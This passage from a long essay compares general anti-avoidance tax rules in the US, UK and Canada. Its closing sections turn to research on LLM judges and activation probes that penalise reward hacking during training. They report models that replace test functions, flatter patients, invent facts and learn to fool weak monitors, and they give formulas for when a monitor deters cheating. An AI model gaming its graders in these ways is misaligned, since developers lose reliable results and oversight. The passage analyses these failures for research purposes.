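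Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge can rule against the taxpayer only if she thinks the arrangement is unreasonable and also concludes that nobody could reasonably hold the opposite view, so the taxpayer wins when informed people sincerely disagree.

Judges must consider all the circumstances, including whether the result fits the principles and policy behind the provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether someone meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. The Act gives examples of warning signs, such as a deduction much larger than the real economic loss. It also gives examples of what may indicate that an arrangement isn't abusive, such as following established practice that the tax authority, HMRC, had accepted.

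HMRC has to prove abuse. Before it acts, it must normally refer the arrangement to an independent advisory panel, whose members come mainly from tax practice and business. The panel's opinion isn't binding, but a court must take it into account, along with any HMRC guidance the panel had approved by the time the taxpayer made the arrangement. Since 2016, taxpayers have also faced a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage that HMRC cancels.

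Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988, in section 245 of its Income Tax Act. The authorities can deny a tax benefit that results from an "avoidance transaction" if the transaction misuses particular provisions or abuses the provisions read as a whole. A court first works out what the provisions are for and then decides whether the transaction frustrates that purpose. This test protects the buyer of solar panels, because using a credit as Parliament intended is not a misuse, however strong the tax motive.

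Parliament strengthened the rule in 2024. Previously it didn't apply to a transaction if the taxpayer had entered into it primarily for genuine purposes other than the tax benefit. Now a transaction counts as an avoidance transaction if the tax benefit was one of its main purposes. A significant lack of economic substance also became an important consideration that tends to show misuse or abuse. One sign of such a lack is that the taxpayer's chance of profit and risk of loss stay almost unchanged, as when someone buys and sells offsetting options. Unlike the American conditions, a lack of substance doesn't settle the case by itself.

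The amendments added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit. Taxpayers can avoid the penalty by disclosing the transaction, or by showing that they reasonably relied on published guidance or court decisions about a nearly identical transaction. A new opening passage describes the rule as a balance between taxpayers' need for certainty and the government's responsibility to protect the tax base.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
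|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Case law from 1935, statute from 2010 | Statute from 2013 | Statute from 1988, strengthened in 2024 |
| Tax motive | Taxpayer needs a substantial purpose besides tax | Tax advantage was a main purpose | Tax benefit was a main purpose |
| What else matters | Meaningful change in economic position | Nobody could reasonably call the arrangement reasonable | Misuse or abuse of the provisions |
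| Penalty | 20% of unpaid tax, 40% if undisclosed | 60% of the cancelled advantage | 25% of the benefit, none if disclosed |

The Ervins' shelter would probably fail all three. The standards differ more on deals with some commercial content and a large tax motive. The British test allows more of those deals, including some that most judges would dislike.

### The objection from fair notice

Critics of these standards complain that people can't tell in advance what the law forbids, and that officials can decide afterwards. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an American advocacy group, makes this case in a brief to the US Tax Court. The brief relies on the constitutional principle that a person must have fair notice of both the forbidden conduct and the severity of the penalty. A penalty with no good-faith defence makes the problem worse, because a taxpayer who made an honest mistake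 about a vague standard pays as much as one who acted cynically.

The group also makes the textualist objection that neither the IRS nor the courts may impose tax consequences that Congress chose not to enact. Textualists hold that judges should uphold a transaction that complies with the words of the law, even if it violates the law's spirit, and that Congress can change the words if the result is absurd.

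Jellum argues that the Treasury's 1994 standard for partnerships comes very close to requiring taxpayers to ignore the tax code and pay what Congress expects them to pay. In her view, the regulation is unconstitutional because Congress never gave the Treasury authority to tell judges how to interpret the law. This objection is weaker against the American statute and the British and Canadian rules because legislatures enacted all three.

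The complaint about notice has some support, because judges disagree about what "relevant" means. Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) reports that Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, reorganised itself and sold a subsidiary to exploit a gap in a 2017 tax law, and sought a refund of about $110 million. The appeals court's majority held that the economic substance doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer tries to obtain a benefit that Congress didn't intend. In the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), Judge Allison Eid dissented from the full court's refusal to rehear the case, arguing that this test leaves too much to courts and the government. She would make relevance a separate first step, based on how judges had used the doctrine in the past. An industry group cited in Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind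 Liberty Global* counted four competing tests for relevance. The American threshold therefore scores poorly on Diver's measure, which is how often readers agree on what a rule means.

In *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (Federal Tax Procedure Blog, 2026), Jack Townsend thinks the dispute over the word matters less than it seems. He reads the statute as keeping the old doctrine and adding a few details about how to apply it, so the only threshold is whether the old doctrine applies. He says the penalty also covers transactions that fail "any similar rule of law". His reading may be fair, but it hardly helps someone work out in advance when the penalty will apply.

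The Taxpayers Protection Alliance wants firmer limits on the doctrine. Courts would never apply it to a choice that the tax code offers, such as financing a business with debt instead of shares. They would apply it only where the relevant provision refers to economic reality or motive, and not where Congress had already written a more specific anti-abuse rule. This last limit would have the odd effect of narrowing the general standard each time Congress added a specific rule. Courts could not then use the general standard against a planner who got around the specific one.

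Purposivists, who interpret a law by its purpose, reply that literal reading makes tax shelters possible. Jellum reports their case fairly, though she rejects the Treasury's regulation. They argue that a detailed tax code always contains gaps, and that judges who accept every literal reading give shelters legitimacy. Without a penalty, a taxpayer who tries a shelter also risks very little, because the worst outcome is paying the tax that was due anyway.

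The Ervins' figures show how little. Let T be the tax each brother hoped to save, F the fees, p the chance that the IRS catches the shelter and wins, and s the penalty as a share of the tax. Leaving aside interest and legal costs, the shelter is worth buying if

(1 − p) × T − p × s × T > F, or p < (1 − F/T) / (1 + s).

With T at $2.7 million and F at $934,100, a brother who faces no penalty comes out ahead on average unless his chance of losing exceeds 65%. A 20% penalty lowers that threshold to 55%, and a 40% penalty lowers it to 47%. A standard that only made buyers repay the tax would therefore deter few of them unless the IRS caught most of them. This is the best argument for a heavy penalty, but the good-faith defence weakens the penalty, since promoters can supply a lawyer's opinion with the product for buyers to rely on.

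Purposivists can also point out that people who buy such products usually know what they are buying. Gary Ervin, who handled the brothers' finances, turned down an earlier proposal that used currency options to create a tax loss. He testified that "there was no investment to it, or none that I saw", a judgment he made without needing a precise definition of economic substance.

Notice is a more serious problem when the taxpayer uses a provision in a roughly ordinary way. In *Harty v. Commissioner*, the case in which the Taxpayers Protection Alliance filed its brief, the sellers used the tax code's default treatment for sales paid in instalments, which taxes the gain as the payments arrive. The IRS contends that the deals around those sales delayed the tax but not the cash, and Preng and colleagues report that it wants the 40% penalty. Under the British test, a judge would first have to decide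 whether anyone could reasonably defend what the sellers did. Under the Canadian test, the sellers could have avoided the penalty by disclosing the transaction. The American statute gives them neither protection, and disclosure would only have halved the penalty.

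## Have general anti-avoidance rules worked?

Canada's general rule has a longer record than the British rule or the American statute. Before officials use the rule against a taxpayer, they normally refer the file to an internal committee. According to Lexpert, the committee considered 1,080 files between 1988 and 2012 and found that the rule applied in 822 (76%). About a fifth of the files involved taking profits out of a company in some form other than a dividend. In another 8%, taxpayers had used stock dividends to create losses, and the committee found that the rule applied every time.

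Very few of these disputes ended in a judgment. Knowledge Bureau's *CRA Gives Guidance on GAAR Rulings* (2013) reports the tax agency's own count of 52 litigated files by June 2013, of which each side had won 26. The government had won 18 and lost 13 since 2005, when the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Canada Trustco*, an early test of the rule. That implies it won 8 of the 21 earlier cases, so its success rate rose from 38% to 58%. The agency attributed the rise to its better understanding of the rule.

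Later counts favour the government more. In Osler's discussion *Current assessing trends*, Canadian tax lawyers put the government's success rate since the appeal court's *Oxford Properties* ruling at 63% in the Tax Court and 86% on appeal. Before that ruling, taxpayers had won slightly more than half the time. Osler's *A new era for the Canadian GAAR* (2023) counts about 24 government losses against more than 1,300 assessments. The agency had already counted 26 losses ten years earlier, so the two figures conflict unless they define a loss differently.

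But win rates are a poor guide to whether the rule works. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, sets out the standard economic account of litigation, in which the two sides go to trial only if they disagree about who would win. A taxpayer with a hopeless case settles, and the agency drops a case it expects to lose. That leaves the close cases, and each side might win about half of those no matter how much avoidance the rule prevents. The rise from 38% to 58% may only mean that one side was slow to learn what judges would accept.

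BLG's *Canada releases consultation paper to strengthen the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (2022) reports that officials used the rule to assess $4.1 billion in the fiscal years 2016 to 2021. That figure leaves out deals that the rule deterred, and deterrence was Weisbach's main reason for wanting such a rule.

### Thirty-five per cent of the votes

The leading Canadian case is *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. A Canadian company can deduct past losses from later profits, but it loses much of this right if someone acquires control of it. Control normally means holding enough voting shares to elect most of the directors.

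The company in the case had been a drug developer and had about $90 million of unused losses and other deductions. An investment firm called Matco acquired the right to 35% of its voting shares and all of its non-voting shares. The old business moved to a new company, leaving the original as a shell, and a contract gave Matco a great deal of influence over what the shell did next. The shell then raised $100 million from the public, invested it in corporate bonds, and used its old losses to reduce the tax on the income.

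Matco never held a majority of the votes, so the specific rule didn't apply. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company by seven to one. The majority held that the restriction exists to stop unrelated people from acquiring a company to use its losses in a different business. Matco had obtained the equivalent of control by contract, which defeated that purpose.

Justice Côté, the lone dissenter, thought that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test based on votes and that the majority had made it uncertain. She had a point about planning, because an investor can no longer rely on staying below 50% of the votes. But the planners had designed the deal around that threshold, and lowering it to 30% would have encouraged them to design the next one around 29%.

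### A loophole that a patch failed to close

The American dispute over the word "relevant" is easier to judge by looking at the plan behind *Liberty Global*, codenamed Project Soy. The Tenth Circuit describes the plan in its ruling.

Under the 2017 tax law, a foreign company could count as American-controlled because the law attributed its shares to an American owner. But the owner paid the new taxes on the company's earnings only if an American actually held shares on the last day of the year. Liberty Global created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary and sold its interest before the year ended. The earnings would escape tax but still support a deduction large enough to cancel the whole $2.4 billion gain on the sale. The plan went through sixteen versions, and the company carried out the final one over four days in December 2018.

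Liberty Global knew that the Treasury might close the gap retroactively, and the Treasury did so in 2019. The company first filed a return that followed the new regulation. Two months later it filed an amended return, arguing that the regulation was invalid, and then sued for a refund. The trial court agreed that the regulation was invalid because the Treasury had issued it without the required public consultation. The government then turned to the general standard and won, so the standard worked as a backup for a specific patch that had failed for a procedural reason.

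By then the company had admitted that the first three steps of Project Soy didn't meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued only that the doctrine wasn't relevant, partly because the steps included "basic business transactions" such as forming a company. In April 2026 two of the three appeal judges rejected this argument and treated the four steps as a single transaction. They warned that advisers would otherwise soon learn to "inoculate" complicated schemes by adding a few basic steps.

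Judge Eid, who dissented, favoured tying the doctrine to the words of the particular tax provision, one of the limits that the Taxpayers Protection Alliance wants. If the provision uses a term such as "loss" or "indebtedness", a court can ask whether the loss or the debt is real. She also noted that no judge had used the word "relevant" in this way before 2010, so both sides had to build their relevance tests from cases that never mentioned such a test. In August three of the full court's twelve active judges voted to rehear the case, too few to reopen it.

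The Tax Court, which hears most American tax disputes, had taken a different view five months before the appeal ruling. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, a couple had deducted payments to small insurance companies that the court found weren't providing real insurance. The judges required a court to decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant before applying the two statutory conditions (Tax Controversy 360, *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination*, 2025). They expressly disagreed with the trial court in *Liberty Global* (Miller & Chevalier, *Tax Court Decision in Patel Clarifies Scope of the Economic Substance Doctrine*).

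Despite the extra step, the Patels still lost and owed the 40% penalty. In March 2026 the Tax Court imposed the same penalty in another small-insurer case, over a $1.1 million deduction, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Couple's Microcaptive Arrangement Penalties Backed By Tax Court* (2026). Federal Tax Procedure (2026) reports that in a third case, *Kadau*, the taxpayers conceded that the doctrine was relevant because they had formed a small captive insurer.

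Within six months, one ruling had more or less settled the question for one type of deal. Korobkin describes how this happens. A law may require landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and a court may decide that a flat without heating isn't habitable. If later courts treat that decision as binding, the standard now contains a rule that flats must have heating. Uncertainty remains for deals that no court has seen, such as Project Soy, which are the ones a general standard is meant to catch.

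### Measured effects on avoidance

A general rule's effect on avoidance is hard to measure because governments usually apply the rule to every taxpayer at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. They may also introduce it alongside other reforms. China's general rule took effect in 2008 as part of a law that also cut the standard company tax rate from 33% to 25% and limited interest deductions. If avoidance fell afterwards, any of these changes could have been the cause.

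Comparing countries has similar problems. In the OECD study *Tax Planning by Multinational Firms*, Johansson, Skeie and colleagues (2017) found that companies shift less profit out of countries with strict anti-avoidance rules but have higher compliance costs there. The study's measure of strictness combines general and specific rules, and countries with strict rules may also have more capable tax offices. The result is consistent with general rules working, but it doesn't isolate their effect.

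Specific rules are easier to study because they often set a numerical limit and countries adopt them at different times. Many deal with debt. A multinational can reduce its tax by having a subsidiary in a high-tax country borrow from a related company elsewhere and deduct the interest, so governments limit how much debt a subsidiary can deduct interest on.

*Thin Capitalization Rules and Multinational Firm Capital Structure* (Blouin, Huizinga and colleagues, 2014) matches these limits in 54 countries from 1982 to 2004 with confidential data on the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Limits on total debt lowered the ratio of debt to assets by 1.9% on average. Limits on borrowing from the parent company lowered the ratio of that borrowing to equity by 6.3%.

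They also found that limits had a larger effect when they applied automatically than when officials had discretion over them. This is nearly a direct comparison of a rule with a standard on the same subject, and the rule did better. But governments choose which kind to adopt, and those that choose automatic limits may differ in other ways from those that rely on officials' judgment.

Other studies test whether companies switch to another method. *The Impact of Thin-Capitalization Rules on the Capital Structure of Multinational Firms* (Buettner, Overesch and colleagues, 2012) used data on nearly all German multinationals. It found that limits on loans from related companies reduced those loans, but the subsidiaries borrowed more from outside lenders. This displacement is perhaps fairly harmless, because interest paid to an unrelated bank still reduces taxable profit but doesn't move the profit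 to another part of the same group.

The result in Chile was worse. *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning* (Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues, 2022) studies a reform of transfer pricing, the prices that related companies charge each other. It uses tax and customs records to compare changes in affected and unaffected firms, which identifies cause and effect better than comparing countries. The reform didn't reduce payments to lower-tax countries or significantly raise the tax that multinationals paid. But tax advisers reported far more work, and interviews with them pointed to a common planning strategy that also appeared in the data.

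So specific rules clearly change the behaviour they target, but taxpayers sometimes move the money out another way. This supports Weisbach's account of what goes wrong with rules. There isn't evidence of the same quality for his remedy, a general standard that deters people from looking for another way.

### Too careful and too bold

A vague law can also change the behaviour of people who aren't trying to avoid anything. Richard Craswell and John Calfee worked out how in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Let x be how far someone goes, B(x) the benefit to them, P(x) the chance that a court punishes them, and S the size of the punishment. They choose the x that gives the largest value of

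B(x) − P(x) × S.

Uncertainty has two opposite effects. Someone who goes too far may escape punishment, which encourages people to go further. But someone who holds back a little more reduces the chance of a wrongful punishment, so it can pay to be more cautious than the law intends. (In the full model S can also depend on x.)

Take a company that pays tax at 20%. Congress meant it to deduct $10 million of some expense, but the wording would allow $15 million. If a court decides that the company claimed too much, the company loses a fixed $2 million in back tax, penalties and costs. The company thinks the court is equally likely to draw the line anywhere within a certain range. Its expected gain, in millions of dollars, is then:

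| Where the court may draw the line | Claims the government checks | Gain from claiming $8m | From $10m | From $15m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8m to $12m | All | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $8m to $12m | One in five | 1.60 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| $4m to $16m | All | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

In the first row the company does best by claiming $8 million. Each extra million would save it $200,000 in tax but add $500,000 to the expected punishment. It therefore gives up $2 million of deductions that Congress wanted it to have and pays $400,000 more in tax.

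In the second row, the government checks only one claim in five, and the company claims the full $15 million. Clearer wording wouldn't help, because even if everyone knew the line was at exactly $10 million, claiming $15 million would be worth $2.6 million on average, compared with $2 million for claiming the right amount.

The third row has full enforcement but a much vaguer line, and the company again claims $15 million. Claiming a million less now reduces the chance of punishment by only a twelfth, which isn't worth the lost tax saving. Craswell and Calfee concluded more generally that a little uncertainty tends to make people too cautious, while a lot can make them too bold.

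Raising the penalty is a clumsy remedy because it can make a company claim too little. If the $2 million in the third row became $2.5 million, the company would cut its claim from $15 million to $4 million, going from $5 million too much to $6 million too little. The United States risks this overreaction by combining an unclear threshold with a penalty that has no good-faith defence.

Loutinsky argues in *Gladwellian Taxation* that the uncertainty is hardest on taxpayers with no interest in avoidance, though she accepts that it also keeps tax planners from going right up to the legal limit.

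American lawyers already advise some of this extra caution. Tax Controversy 360 suggests that clients consider disclosing even "long-respected tax planning transactions" if the IRS might challenge them, because only disclosure with the original return avoids the 40% rate. Disclosure means more paperwork for an honest company and perhaps an audit it wouldn't otherwise have had.

### Can a broad principle be more certain than a detailed rule?

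John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that detailed rules give people more certainty than broad principles only when the regulated activity is simple and stable and not much money is at stake. In complex fields that change quickly and involve large economic interests, he thinks principles can be more certain.

He reasons that a complex field needs many rules, which overlap and conflict. Officials can't keep all of them in mind, so they enforce the ones they remember or care about. Well-paid advisers use one rule to get around another. Even if each rule is precise, nobody can predict how the whole set will apply to a new case.

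His best evidence comes from nursing homes, which he studied with Valerie Braithwaite and other colleagues. American inspectors worked with hundreds of detailed requirements, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards, including one that called for a homelike environment. The Australians agreed with each other more reliably than the Americans did, even though "homelike" seems open to interpretation. With so many requirements to choose from, American inspectors tended to notice different faults in the same home.

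Korobkin gives two further reasons to take the argument seriously. First, a rule specifying which safety device a manufacturer must fit goes out of date when the device becomes cheaper, while a duty to take cost-justified precautions does not. Second, some standards are easy to follow. If the law lets a factory dispose of waste in any "commercially reasonable" way, meaning the way others in the trade do it, the owner may find it simpler to learn the custom than to read a complicated rule.

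In tax, *Corporate Shams* (Blank and Staudt, 2012) gives Braithwaite some support. Blank and Staudt went through nearly a thousand US Supreme Court tax cases decided since 1909 and collected those in which the government alleged that a company had abused the law. They found patterns in these decisions, which most scholars had considered unpredictable. The Court was more likely to find abuse if the transaction was very complex, if the company described it differently in its accounts and on its tax return, or if the company claimed a large refund.

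However, it took a century of cases and a statistical analysis to find these patterns, and they don't match the doctrine's wording. Whether the company had a business purpose mattered less than lawyers and officials assume, so a taxpayer who relied on that wording would have worried about the wrong thing.

*The Substantive Canons of Tax Law* (Choi 2019) describes another source of inconsistency. Judges usually state anti-abuse doctrines as lists of facts to weigh, without reference to the tax provision the taxpayer used, but some judges consider the provision anyway. The split over the word "relevant" is partly a dispute about how to take the provision into account.

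But detailed rules weren't much more certain in the same field. Liberty Global planned Project Soy without knowing whether the Treasury would act, and a court struck down the regulation that followed. A fair comparison has to include later patches as well as the original text, as Braithwaite would insist.

His argument probably fits nursing homes better than tax. The inspectors had similar training and could talk to staff and residents until they agreed about what they were seeing. In a tax case, each side pays lawyers to argue for its own reading. The nursing home evidence also compares two countries whose inspection systems differed in other ways. His claim looks right where the people applying a principle share an understanding of its purpose, but large economic interests, which are one of his conditions, give people a reason to dispute that understanding.

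### What accountants do with a vague standard

Experiments on accountants can hold the transaction constant and change only the wording of the rule. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked experienced preparers of company accounts to classify a lease. American companies preferred to keep leases off the balance sheet because this made them look less indebted. The American rule at the time put a lease on the balance sheet if it covered at least 75% of the asset's life, while the international standard did so if it covered "the major part". The preparers were less likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet under an imprecise standard than under a precise one.

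This fits the first row of the table, where people hold back because the line is somewhat uncertain. But the participants made a hypothetical decision, with no bonus or client at stake.

*The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1995) reports an older experiment in which tax professionals were given a client who wanted an aggressive position. The professionals interpreted a vague standard in the client's favour. Under a stricter and more precise standard, they interpreted the evidence in the client's favour instead and recommended much the same position.

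For *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors to recall times when a client had tried to manipulate its reported earnings, and collected 515 examples. Managers tended to restructure transactions to fit precise accounting standards, but when a standard was vague, they tended to leave the transaction alone and argue about what the standard meant. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when the client had structured a transaction around a precise standard. The examples include only attempts that the auditors noticed, remembered and were willing to report.

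Together, these studies support using vague standards when people expect a sceptical review and have no strong interest in the result. People with a client to please seem to have some room to interpret both vague standards and specific rules in the client's favour.

### How people game a general standard

An adviser can't find the exact edge of a general standard, so she works on the judgment of whoever will apply it.

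The traditional method is to buy a lawyer's opinion. An opinion usually relies on facts that the client supplies, including why it wants the deal. A careful lawyer can therefore write a sound opinion about a transaction that didn't happen as described. Although an opinion doesn't protect the client from the economic substance penalty, Preng and colleagues recommend getting one for a frank assessment of the risk and to help larger companies decide how much money to set aside in their accounts.

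Taxpayers can also prepare evidence of a business purpose in advance. Two weeks after the *Liberty Global* ruling, Federico and Marshall (2026) discussed this for other companies in *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win*. Preng and colleagues likewise advise clients to record their commercial reasons at the time of the deal. This is sensible advice for an honest company, but someone selling a shelter can write the same memo, and a judge who reads it years later may find it hard to tell whether it is honest.

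A real change in economic position is harder to fake than a purpose, but tax planners have tried, by adding a small and unlikely chance of profit to a deal so they could argue it wasn't purely about tax. According to Federal Tax Procedure, Congress wrote the 2010 provision on expected profit to rule out that argument. Congress was adding a specific patch to a general standard because people had learned to satisfy the standard's old wording.

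Research into how judges decide can also help tax planners. Blank and Staudt discuss how corporate lawyers could exploit their findings. The findings suggest that a company could improve its chances in court by using fewer steps and describing the deal the same way in its accounts and on its tax return, though neither change makes the deal less artificial. Government lawyers can use the same findings to choose which cases to fight, but they can't redesign a transaction that has already happened.

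American taxpayers also have some choice of judge. They can dispute a tax bill in the Tax Court before paying it, or pay first and sue for a refund in a district court or the Court of Federal Claims. In 2004 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims wrote in *Coltec* that using the doctrine against a deal that complied with the tax code would violate the separation of powers. Until the appeals court set that decision aside in 2006, taxpayers had a good reason to prefer the Court of Federal Claims. The Tenth Circuit mentions evidence that *Coltec* helped persuade Congress to put the doctrine into the statute.

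The Tax Court follows the appeals court for the taxpayer's region, so a Colorado company can't avoid the *Liberty Global* ruling by suing in the Tax Court. It could still sue in the Court of Federal Claims, whose decisions go to a different appeals court.

Finally, the people a standard governs can influence the standard itself. Loutinsky distinguishes lawyers who arrange ordinary deals from those who sell shelters. Shelter sellers prefer precise rules because they earn their fees by going right up to the limits. Governments often consult practitioners when they draft a general rule, and judges then hear practitioners argue about what it means. If judges read the rule narrowly, it may remain in force but have little effect. Loutinsky's example is the Treasury's 1994 standard for partnerships, which lawyers and judges largely ignored and which she considered effectively dead by 2012.

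Legislatures therefore often have to rewrite their general rules, and Kaplow's one-time cost of creation leaves out the cost of rewriting. Specific rules need more frequent attention, at least in American partnership tax, where Loutinsky lists 16 anti-avoidance provisions that Congress or the Treasury had added or amended since 1984. The list includes changes made after 1994, when the general partnership standard was supposed to make some of them unnecessary.

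## Can a model judge enforce a general standard during training?

Tax courts apply a general standard to a small number of disputed deals, usually years later. In a training run, a judge model can apply one to every rollout, and its decisions immediately affect the behavior of the model being trained. No tax authority could afford such thorough enforcement. But training also has many thousands of chances to reinforce any exploit the judge misses.

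Wong and colleagues, whose judge prompt was the earlier example of a general standard, tested this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments that each contained a loophole. In the coding environment, the model could replace the function that ran its tests. In a medical chat environment, the grader gave full credit for matching a doctor's answer and half credit for a wrong answer that matched the patient's own suggestion, so the model could earn reward by agreeing with patients. In the third, the model wrote short biographies. The grader scored their quality, the number of facts and the share that were true, but gave double weight to the number of facts, which encouraged the model to invent them.

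The researchers gave the judge only the generic description of reward hacking and either penalised or dropped the rollouts it flagged. They ran each setting ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. They counted a run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct answers or if the answers became useless.

They also tested *probes*, small classifiers used to detect signs of a behaviour in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it produces text).

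### How the judge held up

With a simple penalty, most of the coding runs still ended in reward hacking. After the researchers closed the loophole, the models trained under the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, barely more than before training and far fewer than models trained without the loophole.

The judge, Qwen3-235B, had seemed adequate beforehand, scoring 85.7% accuracy on labelled examples. In the first three runs its accuracy fell by 43%, as the model being trained learned to satisfy the judge instead of the standard. Three other judge models not used in those runs also did 30% to 34% worse on the resulting answers, so a team can't count on a second judge to catch what the first one misses. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a similar finding in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors: nine leading judge models made such similar mistakes that together they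 were worth about two independent votes.

More capable judges did better. Models trained under GLM 5.1 hacked less than those trained under Qwen3-235B and solved 19.4% of the test problems, even though the two judges caught nearly the same share of hacks in the labelled examples (67.0% for GLM 5.1 and 67.3% for Qwen3-235B). Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

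This weakens the case for the cheap experiment that Diver's method suggests, running several judges over the same labelled rollouts. That test can rule out a bad judge, but it would have missed the difference between these two judges. A developer also has to measure each judge on what the model writes after training against it. A judge no stronger than the model being trained looks even riskier, because the SocioHack model flagged only 37% of its own loopholes.

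### When honest work pays better

In the coding environment, the model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The judge's penalty was also 3 points. For code that compiles, the possible rewards are:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Successful cheating | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct honest solution | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong honest solution | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Wong and colleagues calculate the average rewards under a monitor that is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. Cheating earns

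3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

The model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly at the point where hacking took off, so an honest attempt earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

The paper describes the final deduction as a penalty on correct attempts. But the average reward for honest work is 1.25 only if the monitor flags 10% of all honest attempts, including failed ones. If it flagged only correct ones, the average would be about 1.45, though honest work earns more reward in both cases.

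The same calculation gives a break-even point. Let r be the share of cheating that the judge catches, f the share of honest work it wrongly flags, and s the share of problems the model can solve. Honest work pays better if

0.5 + 3s − 3f > 3.5 − 3r, or r − f > 1 − s.

The left-hand side is Youden's J, the statistic that Avalon-M1's developers used to remove the reward for guessing. With s at 0.35, the judge needs a J above 0.65. A monitor with accuracy a and equally common errors of both kinds has r = a and f = 1 − a, so it needs

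a > 1 − s/2 = 82.5%.

Qwen3-235B's overall accuracy was above 82.5%, but its errors were not equally common. It rarely flagged honest work and missed a third of the cheating. On the labelled examples, the four judges compare as follows:

| Judge | Cheating caught | Honest work flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.3% | 3.5% | 0.638 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.2% | 11.1% | 0.731 |
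| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% | 0.824 |

Qwen3-235B was therefore just below the break-even point even before the model had adapted to it. GLM 5.1 started slightly lower but did better in training, so a judge's initial J doesn't determine how well it will do.

The formula also shows that harder tasks need a better judge. If the model can solve almost nothing honestly, s is close to zero, and honest work earns more reward than cheating only if the judge is nearly perfect. If the model can solve 60% of the problems, a J of 0.4 is enough.

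A heavier penalty also lowers the required J. With a penalty of P points, honest work scores higher than hacking if (r − f) × P > 3 × (1 − s), so doubling the penalty to 6 halves the required J to about 0.33. Heavier penalties reduced hacking in the experiments. But when the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to a probe's score, 40% of the runs ended up producing useless answers that escaped the penalty, an extreme version of the over-caution in Craswell and Calfee's model.

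### Random errors and errors with a pattern

The figure of 0.8 for cheating assumes that every kind of cheating has the same 90% chance of being caught. Suppose instead that the judge always catches nine tenths of the cheating and always misses the rest, because the missed rollouts share some feature. Cheating still earns 0.8 on average at first:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

But the kind of cheating that the judge misses earns 3.5 every time, compared with 1.25 for honest work. Training makes that kind more common until it accounts for nearly all the cheating, and the judge's catch rate falls from 90% towards zero. If the judge's errors are random, the cheating it misses has no common feature for training to reinforce, so the catch rate stays at 90%.

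Wong and colleagues tested this difference with artificial monitors, made by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real judge and probe, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. By the formula, though, cheating earns more than honest work against a 70% monitor (1.40 versus 0.65). The comparison is therefore probably better evidence that the real monitors did poorly than that a random 70% monitor works well.

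Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise perfect grader for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write text that looked like code and make up the result. Gupta and Joshi put its final accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. When the grader instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning and reached 64.3%. The outcome depended on how often the rewarded habit appeared at the start of training and whether it went with right or wrong answers.

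The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained model would perform. A grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer kept the model from performing as well as it could have. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors at the start but produced an even worse model.

Studies of random errors are more reassuring. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on coding problems with a grader that made random mistakes. The best test score was 0.892 when the grader misjudged 5% of both right and wrong answers, and 0.869 when it misjudged 30% of both. But the score was still 0.781 at 50%, when the grader was no better than a coin toss. The model could evidently solve most of these problems already, so the errors could do little visible damage.

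*Rate or Fate?* (2026) also measures random errors by J. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the theory, the model learns when J is above zero and gets worse when J is below zero. Wong and colleagues' judge needs a J well above zero because it only corrects another grader, the tests, which reward every successful cheat but just 35% of honest attempts. The judge's penalty has to offset that difference.

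Developers can patch a judge, as they patch an environment, by training it on its own failures. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, several training runs on maths problems collapsed because the models had found answers that the judge wrongly accepted. Training the judge on such answers prevented all eight collapses. A new search then found other answers that the improved judges wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

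The survey also includes evidence in favour of judges. Judges with at least 92% accuracy improved the models they trained, while those at or below 81% left them worse than before training. In medical training, a weak judge awarded more and more unearned points as the run went on, but a strong judge showed no such trend. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

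### Detectors that read a model's activations

Wong and colleagues first used a probe trained on general examples of deception. It caught 51% of the hacks in a set of labelled coding examples and flagged 9.6% of the honest responses. Most of the training runs that used the probe to penalise the model ended in hacking, and the probe's readings became less reliable during training.

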